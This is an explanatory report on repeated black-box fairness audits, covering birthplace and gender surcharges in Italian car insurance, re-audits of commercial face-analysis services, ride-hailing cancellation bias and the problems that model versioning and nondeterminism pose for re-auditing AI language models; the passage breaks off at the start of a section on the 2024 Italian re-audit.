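# Repeated fairness audits of changing systems: from insurance prices to AI model releases

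## What a repeated black-box audit compares

A fairness audit tests whether an automated system treats people differently because of a characteristic such as sex, ethnicity or birthplace. Researchers and journalists have audited search engines, advertising systems, face recognition software and insurance prices, mostly from outside the companies. Bandy (2021), in *Problematic Machine Behavior*, reviewed 62 audits of public-facing algorithms, 21 of which dealt with discrimination. A repeated audit runs the same test on the same system again months or years later, and each complete run is called a wave.

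Bandy quotes a definition from the AI researchers Raji and Buolamwini, who describe an audit as the study of outcomes from "a fixed algorithm or defined model". That works well enough for a single wave. But insurers revise their prices and AI developers replace their models, sometimes several times a year, so by the second wave the auditor may be running the same test on a different system with the same name.

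In a black-box audit, the auditor chooses the inputs and sees only the outputs, without access to the code, internal parameters or instructions from the company. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, compare this to crash-testing a car, whereas an auditor with fuller access could also inspect every component. Because the test does not use the system's internals, the auditor can repeat it unchanged after the company has rebuilt them, as long as the system still takes the same kind of input and gives the same kind of output. However, a black-box audit cannot establish what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice.

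### One pair of drivers

Two people ask an Italian comparison website for a car insurance quote. Both are 32, live in Rome, drive the same car the same distance each year and have the same claims record. One enters Milan as birthplace and the other enters Ghana. Suppose the cheapest quote is €600 for the first and €660 for the second. The auditor records the difference, €60. This is a paired test, which compares the outputs for two cases that are identical except for one attribute. In *Algorithmic Audit of Italian Car Insurance*, Fabris, Mishler and colleagues (2021) built 2,160 driver profiles to repeat this comparison across different ages, cities, cars and claims records.

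The standard behind the test is fairness through unawareness. Write the system as a function *f* that takes a protected attribute *s* (here birthplace) and everything else about the case, *x*. The system meets the standard if

*f*(*s*, *x*) = *f*(*s′*, *x*) for every *s*, *s′* and *x*.

Changing the protected attribute alone must not change the output. An insurer can meet this standard and still charge men more on average if it prices by engine size, because men more often drive cars with powerful engines. The European guidelines cited by Fabris and colleagues permit this difference. Testing for equal average outcomes would instead mean comparing whole groups, as New York City's audits of hiring software do with the rates at which a tool selects men and women.

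Averages can hide violations of this standard. If a Ghanaian birthplace adds €50 to one quote and takes €50 off another, the mean difference is zero, even though birthplace changed both prices. Fabris and colleagues therefore looked at the whole spread of differences as well as the median. One genuine difference is enough to show that a system violates the standard, but matching quotes can't prove that it complies, because profiles nobody tried might still be priced differently.

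### Control pairs

Quotes can also change for reasons unrelated to birthplace, so not every difference between them is genuine. The insurer may update its prices between the two queries. The website may respond to how long a visitor has been browsing, or the company may be testing different prices on different visitors.

A control pair measures this background movement. The auditor sends the same query twice, and any difference between the two answers is noise because the driver's details are the same. Fabris and colleagues sent their queries in blocks of twelve, covering every combination of two genders and six birthplaces in random order, and repeated the first query at the end of each block. More time passed between the two queries in a control pair than between most of the birthplace pairs in the same block, so the control pairs should overstate the noise, if anything. When the researchers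 averaged the five cheapest quotes for each profile, 89% of control pairs agreed to within €5, compared with fewer than 10% of birthplace pairs, a gap too large to be explained by noise of the size seen in the control pairs.

Every wave needs its own control pairs because the noise can change along with the system. *Testing software for non-discrimination* (Rondina, Vetrò and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2024 repeat of the Italian audit in which 98% of control pairs fell within the same €5 margin.

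Language models are much noisier. They produce text by drawing each next piece from a list of weighted possibilities, so the same question can get different answers. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is, and at zero the model should always take the most likely piece. Even then, commercial services do not always return identical answers, according to Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran sixteen invented patient cases through a model ten times each, with nothing changed, and recorded six yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to move the patient to intensive care. Two identical runs disagreed 8.7% of the time, and across six models the figure ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%. An auditor who changed a patient's ethnicity and saw 8% of the first model's decisions flip could not report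 that as discrimination, because about as many flip when nothing changes.

An auditor can just as easily make the opposite mistake of treating a flip rate within the noise as evidence of fairness. Suppose a model admits a patient to hospital in 50% of runs under one description and in 60% under another. Two runs under the first description will disagree half the time (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5), and so will one run under each description (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6), even though the model admits one kind of patient ten percentage points more often. Bellibatlu and colleagues show that the expected flip rate between two conditions is the average of their noise rates (how often two runs under the same condition disagree) plus the *square* of the difference in probability, so a shift of 0.1 adds only 0.01. To detect such a shift, the auditor has to count which way the flips go.

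Repeating a query cannot catch a further problem with text. Changing "he" to "she" alters a patient's gender, but it also alters the wording, and models react to wording. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and 14.9% of the answers changed. When they instead paraphrased a sentence and kept the gender the same, 14.1% changed. The difference between the two rates was not statistically significant. They concluded that a gender swap should be compared with a harmless rewording of about the same length. With this stricter control, they still found a clear gender bias when models guessed people's occupations from short biographies. An insurance form, where birthplace is one field among many, probably suffers less from this problem.

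### What can change between two waves

An audit of an AI model tests several components together, and the company can change most of them separately. The weights are the numbers that training produces, and they store what the model has learned. The system prompt is a set of instructions that the developer, or a business building on the model, places before the user's message, often where the user can't see it. Safety filters screen requests and answers and can block some of them. Default settings control things like how long the model reasons before it replies. The serving hardware and software are the chips that run the model and the programs that carry requests to it and return its answers.

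A model's behaviour can change even when its weights do not. In *Model IDs and versioning*, a page of technical documentation, Anthropic promises that the weights behind a given Claude model name will stay the same. It also says that the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can change, and that updates to them occasionally produce small differences in behaviour.

The differences are not always small. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints in spring 2026 to three changes in products built around the model, including the programming tool Claude Code. On March 4 the company lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium. On March 26 it introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in some sessions. On April 16 it added a line to the system prompt limiting the length of answers, which lowered performance by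 3% in one later evaluation. Anthropic had undone all three changes by April 20.

The API, the interface through which other companies' software calls the model, was unaffected throughout those weeks. An auditor who had sent paired tests through the API in February and again in mid-April would have missed all three changes, while one using Claude Code would have tested a system with different settings. The complaints were about the quality of the work, and nobody reported a change in how the tool treated different groups. But a paired test passes through the same layers, so an auditor who does not record how the test reached the model cannot say which system the result describes.

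Repairs also count as changes. On September 25, 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed a fault in how both models received images. The models' names stayed the same, but OpenAI's *Changelog* advises customers who use images to rerun their evaluations. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that a model's responses can also change significantly with the number and version of the chips that run it and the number of requests they process together.

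*Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) distinguishes version drift, where a company changes how it serves a model that itself stays the same, from product drift, where the company replaces, redirects or removes the model behind a name. The two can look identical to an outside auditor.

### Snapshots and aliases

An auditor who wants to test the same model twice first checks whether its name is a dated snapshot or an alias. A dated snapshot is a model name with a fixed date in it, such as gpt-4.1-2025-04-14, which the provider offers as an unchanging version. According to OpenAI's reference page *GPT-6 Astra*, snapshots let customers "lock in a specific version of the model". An alias is a general name that the provider can later point to a different model. OpenAI's alias chat-latest points to whatever model ChatGPT's paying subscribers currently get, and the company updated it on August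 6, October 7 and November 24, 2026. An auditor who ran one wave in September and another in December under that name tested different models.

The form of a model's name does not reliably show whether it refers to a fixed version. Anthropic's older alias claude-sonnet-4-5 points to the newest dated snapshot of that model, whereas claude-sonnet-4-6 has the same form but is a fixed snapshot. Anthropic calls the confusion "a common misconception". OpenAI lists only the plain name for GPT-6 Astra, with no dated version. A provider can also redirect a name that looks specific. Since October 8, 2026, Google has automatically sent requests for gemini-3.7-flash to gemini-3.8-flash. Customers' software keeps working after such a change, and so does an auditor's script, but the script will attribute the new model's answers to the old model unless it also records which model replied.

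What holds a model still, then, is the provider's promise about a name, and that promise may cover the weights alone.

### Three questions for a second wave

Suppose a first wave found that drivers born abroad paid more than drivers born in Milan, and the auditor returns four years later. The second wave could serve three purposes, each of which requires different evidence.

A repeated audit can check whether an earlier finding replicates, for example whether drivers born abroad still pay more for insurance. The disparity has persisted if it appears again in the same direction. Some details of the test can change between audits. Rondina and colleagues replaced the original study's foreign birthplaces, Romania, Ghana and Laos, with Morocco and China, and could still check whether a foreign birthplace raised the price.

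An increase in a surcharge is harder to establish than the surcharge itself. The pairs have to match across waves as well as within them, because the difference between a Ghanaian surcharge in 2020 and a Moroccan one in 2024 is not a trend. The change between waves also includes the noise of both. Suppose the average surcharge was €50 in the first wave and €65 in the second, each with a standard error of €10. Each surcharge is clearly above zero, but if the waves are independent, the standard error of the change is √(10² + 10²), or about €14, so a rise of €15 could easily be chance. The result also depends on the unit. If all premiums rose by 30% between the waves, the surcharge grew in euros but not as a share of the premium. The same problems face anyone looking for a fairness regression, meaning a disparity that is larger in a new version of an AI model than in the version it replaces.

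Neither wave of a repeated audit measures the next version of a system. How well past results predict that version's behavior depends on where the disparity comes from, which a black-box audit does not reveal. A bias that came from a single line in a system prompt may disappear when someone deletes the line, while one that came from training data may well reappear in a successor trained on similar data. Facchini expects this of some biases, but Cen and Alur caution that models trained on the same data can still differ substantially in fairness because many other parts of the training process affect the result. Facchini tests one unchanged model name on two dates and, in a separate study, compares older models with their successors. A single old model and its successor provide only one observation of what happens at a release. To estimate the probability that a disparity will carry over to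 the next release, an auditor would need to count how often it did so across a series of releases.

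## 2010 to 2020: birthplace in Italian car insurance prices

Every driver in Italy must have liability insurance, and until 2010 insurers freely used nationality to set the price. That year a Tunisian man who had lived in Italy for well over a decade asked the insurer Genialloyd to cover a truck. The company quoted €597, then raised the price by €170, almost 30%, when it noticed his citizenship. He sued in November. According to Cronache di ordinario razzismo, an Italian website that documents racism, Genialloyd first defended the surcharge with accident statistics from countries outside the European Union. It later settled by dropping citizenship from its pricing.

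### From citizenship to birthplace

In 2005 COSPE, an Italian non-profit organisation, noticed that some insurers' online forms asked about nationality. Two of its researchers then checked a few companies periodically but did not publish the results. COSPE ran a larger test in July, September and November 2011, which Pietravalle, Garavello and Enwereuzor describe in *Relazione sul monitoraggio delle polizze RC auto*. Of the 30 insurers whose websites produced a quote, 22 never asked for citizenship, place of birth or tax code. Six of the eight that did ask quoted a Moroccan a higher price than an Italian when the researchers changed only the name and the nationality. In July the insurer Quixa quoted €548 to the Italian and €1,100 to the Moroccan.

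By September, Quixa's surcharge for Moroccans had fallen from 101% to 50%. The fall may not be due to a change in Quixa's pricing, because the July quotes were for two women in different provinces with different cars, while the September quotes were for only one woman and one car.

Foreign residents had meanwhile complained to UNAR, the government's anti-racial discrimination office, which opened talks with the insurers' association and the insurance regulator. According to Cronache di ordinario razzismo, the regulator found that 25% of the companies it sampled charged more based on nationality. One company told UNAR that it used birthplace as a proxy for the country where a driver got their licence, because traffic rules and road signs differ between countries. On January 31, 2012, UNAR recommended that insurers charge Italian and non-Italian citizens the same premium, all else being equal.

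More lawsuits followed. According to Cronache di ordinario razzismo, Zurich had quoted €465 to an Italian driver and €665 to a Romanian or Senegalese driver with the same details. Zurich maintained that citizenship predicts how people drive and therefore how risky they are. Zurich and Quixa agreed to stop using citizenship, and Admiral did the same in 2012, but Cronache di ordinario razzismo noted that other insurers had not. The European Commission considered these surcharges a breach of EU law because citizenship does not affect a person's ability to drive, but Blitz Quotidiano reported that it did not open infringement proceedings against Italy at that point.

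UNAR's recommendation and the settlements dealt with citizenship, but two of the insurers in COSPE's test had asked only for place of birth. In November 2014 the regulator, IVASS, addressed place of birth in a non-binding letter to every insurer operating in Italy. According to Cronache di ordinario razzismo, IVASS objected that some companies charged more to people born in certain countries, and asked all insurers to ignore country of birth in their quotes and contracts.

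The rule on gender is stricter. A European directive of 2004 barred insurers from charging men and women different premiums, but it let member states keep differences supported by accurate statistics. In *Association Belge des Consommateurs Test-Achats ASBL and Others v Conseil des ministres* (2011), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that an exemption with no end date defeated the directive's purpose, and declared the exemption invalid from December 21, 2012. Italy had allowed gender in car insurance pricing, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Council Directive 2004/113/EC to insurance* (2011).

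Insurers may still collect the information. The European Commission lets them use gender to calculate their reserves, for example. In 2020, Italian insurance websites still required both gender and birthplace before showing a price.

### The July 2020 audit

Fabris and colleagues tested whether those answers affected the price on a popular comparison website, where the insurance groups on offer covered more than 60% of the Italian market. They varied seven details: two genders, six birthplaces, three ages (18, 25 and 32), three cities of residence, two cars, two yearly mileages and six claims histories. Of the 2,592 possible combinations, they dropped 432 because Italian law does not let 18-year-olds drive the more powerful car, which left the 2,160 profiles. The drivers were otherwise identical. For instance, all were employed, single and childless.

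The birthplaces were Milan, Rome, Naples, Romania, Ghana and Laos. More than 1.1 million Romanian citizens, about 50,000 Ghanaians and 69 Laotians lived in Italy at the time. Hardly any insurer could have had enough Laotian customers to estimate how often they crash. If a Laotian birthplace raised the price, the increase probably came from someone's judgement rather than data about Laotian drivers.

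The researchers grouped the profiles into 180 blocks of twelve queries, one block for each combination of the five details other than gender and birthplace. They also randomized the order of the blocks, which kept gradual price changes from lining up with age or city. To avoid disrupting the website, they collected fewer than 200 result pages a day over 17 days in July 2020. Each page showed between 5 and 12 prices, for a total of 19,608 quotes from nine companies.

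They planned to end every block with a control query, but because of a design flaw they ran these only for the last 71 blocks. The order was random, so the drivers in those blocks should resemble the rest. But the audit did not measure the website's noise in the first part of the month, when it may have been higher.

### How the researchers compared the prices

To compare two result pages, the researchers reduced each to a single price, using either the cheapest quote or the mean of the five cheapest. The cheapest quote is what a driver who cares only about cost would pay. The mean better describes the market for someone comparing several offers.

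They then subtracted one price from the other within each pair. For birthplace, Milan was the baseline, so a positive difference is a surcharge for being born elsewhere. Each of the other five birthplaces had 360 pairs. For gender, there were 1,080 pairs, and a positive difference means the woman paid more.

The share of ties is the percentage of pairs whose prices were within €5 of each other. The median is the middle difference when they are sorted by value. One pair in twenty falls below the 5th percentile and one in twenty above the 95th, so the distance between the two shows how far prices moved, excluding the most extreme cases. A sign test counts the positive and negative differences, ignoring their size, and calculates how often chance alone would produce a count at least that lopsided if both directions were equally likely.

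| Pair | Median, cheapest quote | Ties, cheapest quote | Median, five cheapest | Ties, five cheapest | 5th to 95th percentile, five cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rome vs Milan | €10 | 23% | €7 | 5% | −€202 to €240 |
| Naples vs Milan | €27 | 27% | €53 | 6% | −€50 to €331 |
| Romania vs Milan | €17 | 37% | €39 | 9% | −€86 to €225 |
| Ghana vs Milan | €57 | 30% | €84 | 5% | −€48 to €521 |
| Laos vs Milan | €56 | 30% | €78 | 6% | −€60 to €437 |
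| Woman vs man | €0 | 78% | €0 | 39% | −€173 to €187 |
| Control pairs | €0 | 93% | €0 | 89% | −€6 to €11 |

Drivers born outside Milan usually paid more, and the difference was highly significant under a sign test in all five birthplace comparisons. For Ghana, the probability of getting such a lopsided count by chance was below 1 in 10⁶⁰, but that figure treats the pairs as independent even though a handful of pricing formulas generated them all. The size of the surcharges is more informative. On the five cheapest quotes, 5% of Ghanaian-born profiles had a surcharge above €521, while only 5% of control pairs differed by more than €11 in the same direction.

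The surcharge for being born in Naples was larger than the one for being born in Romania. Fabris and colleagues knew of no earlier evidence that insurers charged different prices to people born in different Italian cities, and the regulator's letter had asked only about country of birth. The median surcharge for Rome was only €7, but the price differences were spread more widely than Romania's. Being born in Rome often changed the price a great deal, raising it for some drivers and lowering it for others.

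Surcharges were mostly smaller on the cheapest quote than on the five cheapest, and ties between birthplaces were far more common. One would expect this if some insurers ignore birthplace, because when one of them makes the cheapest offer, the best price is the same wherever the driver was born.

Six years after the regulator's letter, birthplace still affected what drivers paid. The researchers replaced the companies' names with codes, so the published results don't show which insurers had ignored the letter, or whether the companies that charged Moroccans more in 2011 were among those charging Ghanaians more in 2020.

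### A median of zero

The median difference between women and men was zero on both measures, and neither sign test found that one gender was quoted higher prices significantly more often (p = 0.053 for the cheapest quote and 0.21 for the five cheapest). Insurers could still have been using gender, since surcharges for some women and discounts for others can cancel out in a median and a sign test, as they can in a mean.

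Among the five cheapest quotes, 61% of gender pairs differed by more than €5, compared with 11% of control pairs. One woman in twenty was quoted at least €187 more than the matching man, and one in twenty at least €173 less. The European rule protects each woman as an individual, so discounts for some women don't justify higher prices for others, even if the differences balance out on average.

Those figures show that gender affected the result page, but they don't show that any insurer priced the same policy differently, because the two pages may have listed different insurers.

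### Missing quotes

In 2014 IVASS tested seven driver profiles on six comparison websites. Riskier drivers seemed to get fewer quotes, but seven profiles were too few to be sure. Some of the websites blamed timeouts, which occur when an insurer's computers don't reply quickly enough.

Across the 2,160 profiles, the number of quotes clearly varied with the driver's characteristics. Drivers aged 18 saw 7.1 quotes on average, and those aged 32 saw 9.8. One company never appeared for an 18-year-old, and another never appeared for drivers in the worst claims class. A third company always appeared for residents of Milan and Rome, but for only 26% of the Naples profiles. Timeouts would not produce such consistent differences between groups, but they may well explain why 17% of the control pairs differed by a single quote.

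Drivers can pay more when an insurer doesn't give them a quote. When Fabris and colleagues matched 18-year-olds with 32-year-olds who were otherwise identical, the company with the best price for the older driver was absent from the younger driver's page in 26% of pairs. Italian law requires insurers to offer liability cover to every driver, whatever the risk. One company, which appeared on only 4% of pages, seemed to concentrate on Italian-born drivers with no claims history. An audit that compared only that company's prices would have missed this, because a driver who gets no quote has no price to compare.

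Missing quotes also explain most of the largest gender gaps. In 84% of the 5% of gender pairs where the man's cheapest quote was furthest below the woman's, the company with the man's best price was absent from the woman's page. Some of these absences may have been random, as they were in the control pairs, so the extreme cases are weak evidence that any insurer's formula uses gender, and testing that requires following a single policy.

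### One insurer's own website

The researchers did follow a single policy in the second half of December 2020, mainly to find out whether the comparison website was causing the differences. They repeated the procedure for this policy on the insurer's own site, using 32-year-old drivers with good claims records. This gave 288 quotes and 24 control queries. The comparison website had shown the same policy for all of these drivers in July.

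The surcharges also appeared on the insurer's own website. The median surcharge for a Naples birthplace was €144 there, compared with €143 on the comparison website. For Ghana and Laos it was €213, compared with €243, and one driver in twenty faced a surcharge of at least €1,116. For Romania it was zero, compared with €6. All but one of the 24 control pairs matched to within €5. For this product, the birthplace surcharges therefore came from the insurer, and any effect of the comparison website was much smaller.

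On each website, quotes for a matching man and woman differed by more than €5 in about one pair in five. Missing quotes cannot explain these differences, so this insurer's formula probably used gender, but the amounts were small. On the insurer's site, only one woman in twenty was quoted €14 or more above the matching man. The evidence is also weaker than for birthplace because there were only 24 control pairs.

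On the insurer's site, the figures for Ghana and Laos were identical on every measure. The company had probably put the two countries in one group, which would explain how it could set a price for people born in Laos despite having almost no Laotian customers. The insurer also asked when the driver had arrived in Italy. The researchers entered 2004, two years before the driver got a licence, so the insurer could see that this person had not learned to drive abroad. One company had told UNAR that birthplace is a proxy for foreign driving lessons, but that largely fails to explain this insurer's prices.

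The December check was a small second wave, but both the date and the website had changed. Either change could explain the fall from €243 to €213, and Fabris and colleagues did not try to separate their effects.

### Four insurers that used neither

Four of the nine companies did not appear to use gender or birthplace directly in their prices. This is further evidence that the comparison website did not cause the price differences, since it would have had to add surcharges to only some companies' quotes. Fabris and colleagues also take this to mean that insurers do not fundamentally need to use these attributes.

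A business need would not legally justify pricing by gender, because the European court struck down the exemption for cases where accurate statistics show that men and women differ in risk. This defence is more plausible for birthplace, since the regulator's letter was not binding and insurers had long maintained that nationality predicts accidents.

Four insurers ignored birthplace while selling the same compulsory cover on the same page as rivals that used it, so it is hard to argue that an insurer has to price by birthplace. If foreign-born drivers cost much more to insure, a company that ignored birthplace would attract the customers its rivals surcharge, and would lose money on them unless it charged everyone a little more. The four companies evidently accepted this risk or did not believe it existed.

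But birthplace could help predict claims even if it isn't necessary for doing so. The audit collected prices but no accident records, so it cannot show whether foreign-born drivers make more claims than other drivers with the same age, city and history. The four companies may also have treated birthplace differently for drivers the audit didn't test. To defend its surcharge on statistical grounds, an insurer would need to publish claims data for each country of birth, and it would have almost no data for Laos.

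## 2018 to 2022: re-audits after which the measured gap shrank or moved

Companies that sell face analysis software reacted much faster to an audit published in February 2018 than Italian insurers had to the regulator's letter. When researchers repeated the test that August, software from the three companies named in the February audit made far fewer mistakes on the faces it had handled worst.

### The Gender Shades audit and its repeat

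Face analysis software guesses attributes such as gender and age from a photograph of a person. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested the gender guesses of commercial services from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii (Face++). In April and May 2017 they submitted photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three Nordic countries. A dermatologist had rated each person's skin on a six-point scale, and the researchers grouped the ratings into lighter and darker.

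Because every face belonged to a different person, the researchers compared each service's error rates across groups instead of using a paired test. Photographs from the African parliaments tended to be lower quality, which might have produced a gap on its own. But South Africa's photographs were about as sharp as the European ones, and among the South African members, Microsoft's service misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women and nobody else.

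The researchers sent their results to the companies on December 19, 2017, and published them with the companies' names two months later. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) ran the same photographs through new versions of the three services on August 21, 2018, and added Amazon and Kairos. The table shows the percentage of each group that each service misclassified, with the 2017 figures from *Gender Shades*.

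| Service | Darker women, 2017 | Darker men, 2017 | Lighter women, 2017 | Lighter men, 2017 | Darker women, 2018 | Lighter men, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| Face++ | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 | 4.1 | 0.5 |
| IBM | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 | 17.0 | 0.3 |
| Amazon | not tested | not tested | not tested | not tested | 31.4 | 0.0 |
| Kairos | not tested | not tested | not tested | not tested | 22.5 | 0.0 |

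The photographs included about 270 darker-skinned women. Microsoft's service misclassified roughly 56 of them in 2017 and about 4 in 2018. IBM's error rate for these women only halved, and they still had the highest error rate of any group at all three companies. Overall error also fell, by 5.7 to 8.3 percentage points, so the gap shrank because the services became more accurate for darker-skinned women.

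### Checking the dates

Raji and Buolamwini write that all three companies released new versions within seven months of the original audit. The seven months start from the notice of December 2017, but the two sets of tests were about fifteen months apart. The measured change therefore also includes any improvement a company made in the second half of 2017, before it had heard of the results.

IBM had probably begun work on its new model around May or June 2017, half a year before it received the paper. In MIT Media Lab's *Study finds gender and skin-type bias in commercial artificial-intelligence systems*, from February 2018, IBM's Ruchir Puri says the company had been working on the model for roughly eight to nine months. He adds that the model was not specifically a response to the paper, although IBM did take up the questions the paper raised.

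The link is easier to make for Microsoft, which said in June 2018 that its update responded to recent concerns about skin tone and gender. Its engineers had expanded the training data, collected more images with a focus on skin tone, gender and age, and improved the classifier. Fortune (2018) reported that Megvii had not said publicly whether it would improve Face++, yet Face++ made the largest gain of the three.

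*Actionable Auditing Revisited* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2023) republishes the August 2018 measurements for a wider audience, with added commentary on later events. Later papers have described it as a replication after three years, but there was no third wave, and counting it as a separate replication counts the same test twice.

### Did naming the companies make the difference?

Raji and Buolamwini argue that publicly naming several rivals at once pressured each of them to improve. Fabris and colleagues instead replaced the Italian insurers' names with codes. If naming works, withholding the names gave the insurers less reason to improve, so it matters how strong the evidence is that it works.

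A standard way to estimate the effect is to subtract the improvement at companies nobody named from the improvement at the named ones:

effect = (named before − named after) − (unnamed before − unnamed after).

Nobody measured the unnamed companies in 2017, so their improvement can't be compared with that of the named companies. If Kairos had misclassified 42% of darker-skinned women that year, it would have improved about as much as Microsoft, and naming would seem to have made no difference. If its rate had already been the 22.5% found in the re-audit, it would not have improved at all. Raji and Buolamwini acknowledge that they can't tell how fast the unnamed companies were improving.

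The comparison with Amazon and Kairos shows that in August 2018 a company could still be selling a classifier about as bad as the named companies' had been in 2017. The fixes Microsoft and Megvii made had not spread across the whole industry on their own. I consider this modest evidence that the audit had an effect, but it cannot separate the effect of being named from the effect of receiving the results, because no company received its results privately and stayed anonymous. The first audit also had some effect on Amazon and Kairos. Kairos had responded to it publicly, and Raji and Buolamwini chose the company partly for that reason.

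When the results for Amazon's system were published in January 2019, its cloud division, AWS, responded with a post titled *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*. AWS complained that the researchers had tested an outdated version, from before a significant set of improvements in November 2018. In its own test of more than 12,000 images, Amazon found no significant difference in accuracy between ethnic groups. Publication can't have prompted the November update, which came first, though Amazon may have anticipated the criticism.

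### The general problem or the published test

A company can do well on a repeated test by fixing the underlying fault or by fixing only what the test measures. Raji and Buolamwini had not given any company the parliaments' photographs between the two waves, but the photographs were on public websites and the first paper explained how to rebuild the collection. IBM built its own version and reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women, compared with the 17.0% that Raji and Buolamwini measured. Much of the difference may come from scoring, because IBM counted only answers with a confidence score above 99%.

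Re-auditing with new faces is a better check than reusing the original ones. In October 2019 Raji, Gebru and colleagues (2020), in *Saving Face*, tested Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai, which was new to these audits, on photographs of 80 celebrities. The gap in gender accuracy between the best-served and worst-served groups was 0.25 percentage points at Microsoft, 0.5 at Amazon and 19.1 at Clarifai. Clarifai's result shows that the photographs were hard enough to reveal a gap. Microsoft's improvement had carried over to faces outside the original test, and Amazon's service now did well too.

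The improvement had not carried over to other tasks. When the same services guessed the celebrities' ages, Microsoft's and Amazon's were each about 29 percentage points less accurate for darker-skinned women than for the best-served group. Raji and colleagues suggest that audits may push companies to fix only the task they were publicly tested on. The age result is a little harder to interpret than the gender one, since the lighter-skinned women in the collection were on average five years younger than the darker-skinned women, and some ages may be easier to guess. The age gap also hadn't been measured before, so it could have been shrinking.

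In *Two-Face* (2021), Jaiswal, Duggirala and colleagues repeated the celebrity test. Gender accuracy had hardly changed, but age accuracy had fallen by 17 points at Amazon and 21 at Microsoft. The gap in age accuracy between the best and worst groups had also narrowed, to 19 points at Amazon and 16 at Microsoft. An auditor who tracked only that gap would have recorded progress even though overall age accuracy had fallen.

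Or the scoring may have changed. Raji and colleagues accepted an age guess within "an 8-year acceptance margin", and Jaiswal and colleagues allowed four years on either side of the true age. If Raji and colleagues meant eight years on either side, Jaiswal and colleagues would have found lower accuracy even with identical software.

The improvement in gender guesses looks less complete on other photographs. Jaiswal and colleagues also used the Chicago Face Database, a set of studio portraits with standard lighting. On these, Face++ was 21 points less accurate for Black women than for the groups it classified most accurately. Its gap on the parliamentarians had been 3.6 points in 2018. Either Face++ had become worse since then, or its fix had never worked well beyond pictures like the parliamentarians'. Nobody tested it on the portraits in 2018, so it isn't possible to tell which.

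On another set of photos, FairFace, Microsoft's gap was 20 points, and its service was least accurate for Black men. The gap may come from face detection, the step before gender classification. The service found no face in 1,283 of the 7,000 photos. Its overall gender accuracy was 80%, close to the 82% of faces it detected, so Jaiswal and colleagues must have counted most undetected faces as errors. Raji and Buolamwini had excluded undetected faces, so by their method a service would appear to improve if it stopped detecting the faces it tended to misclassify.

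Some services became harder to test. IBM, which had the largest remaining gap of the three named companies, removed facial recognition from its public interface in September 2019, and Kairos put its services behind an expensive paywall. Raji and colleagues point out that business customers might still have been using products that outside auditors could no longer easily reach.

### From the ride request to the cancellation

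The steps are even clearer in ride-hailing apps, where a driver accepts a request and can then cancel before picking up the passenger. For *Racial and Gender Discrimination in Transportation Network Companies*, Ge, Knittel and colleagues (2016) sent test passengers on nearly 1,500 rides in Seattle and Boston in 2015 and 2016. At the time, Lyft drivers saw a passenger's name and photograph before accepting, while drivers for UberX, Uber's standard service, saw only the name, and only after accepting.

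In Boston, each test passenger used two accounts, one with a name that sounded white and one with a name that sounded Black. UberX drivers cancelled 10.1% of requests under the Black-sounding names and 4.9% under the white-sounding ones. Lyft showed no such difference, presumably because a Lyft driver who didn't want a passenger could ignore the request instead of cancelling it. Ge and colleagues considered removing names from bookings but warned that this could lead to unequal treatment in other ways.

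Several platforms later removed information about race and gender from the initial request. Mejia and Parker (2021, *When transparency fails*) tested one of them in Washington, D.C., in October and November 2018, randomly varying the rider's name and photograph. They found no bias at the request stage. But after a driver accepted and could see the rider's picture, the cancellation rate was about 3% for white riders and 8% for Black riders, according to *New research finds racial bias in rideshare platforms* (2020).

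Mejia and Parker's *Online Appendix for "When Transparency Fails"* describes an earlier, similar experiment from autumn 2017. The app took about 25 seconds to find a driver and quoted a wait of about six minutes, regardless of who requested the ride. Drivers then cancelled on 25 of 788 white riders (3.2%) and 50 of 779 Black riders (6.4%), a difference that chance would rarely produce. Most of the difference arose outside rush hour. At peak times, when fares were higher, the rates were 3.1% and 4.6%, a difference that could be due to chance.

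Mejia and Parker also put a rainbow filter on some profile pictures to signal support for LGBT people. They report more cancellations for these riders in both years, but the evidence for this bias comes from the 2018 run. In 2017, drivers cancelled on 39 of 781 riders with the filter and 36 of 786 without it, a difference too small to give much support.

An auditor who measured only how quickly riders found a driver would have concluded that the platform's change had worked. In an LSE Business Review article, Mejia and Parker suggest that riders may be better off if biased drivers refuse them immediately, because a rider whose driver cancels later has already spent time waiting.

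Whether the bias moved is less certain. Mejia and Parker did not test their platform before the change, and the earlier audit covered other cities. UberX drivers in Boston were already cancelling more often on passengers with Black-sounding names. If the Washington platform had worked like UberX, the bias at the second step may have existed before the change. A move is more plausible for a platform like Lyft, where drivers used to see who the passenger was before accepting a ride.

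In either case, a repeated test has to cover every step that involves a decision. A face analysis audit has to test face detection as well as classification, and an insurance audit has to check whether a driver gets a quote as well as the price. Language models can combine several decisions in one answer. In repeated tests of DeepSeek's model, a disparity shifted from the amount of funding to whether to fund at all.

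The auditor has to record these steps in the first wave, because nobody can measure them later. In Seattle, Ge and colleagues had not expected drivers to accept rides and then cancel, so they did not clearly instruct their test passengers to log cancellations. They corrected this in Boston, but a later audit of Seattle would have no reliable baseline for cancellation rates.

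## 2024: the Italian price audit run again

In the second half of January 2024, three and a half years after the first Italian audit, Rondina and colleagues queried the same comparison website again, using a longer list of invented drivers. They sent 7,680 queries in two weeks. Six insurers offered quotes, compared with nine in 2020. *Auditing online software for bias* (Regragui, 2024), a master's thesis based on the same queries, identifies the website as Facile.it and the insurers as Admiral, Linear, Genertel, Iptiq, Quixa and Allianz Direct.

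### A different set of drivers

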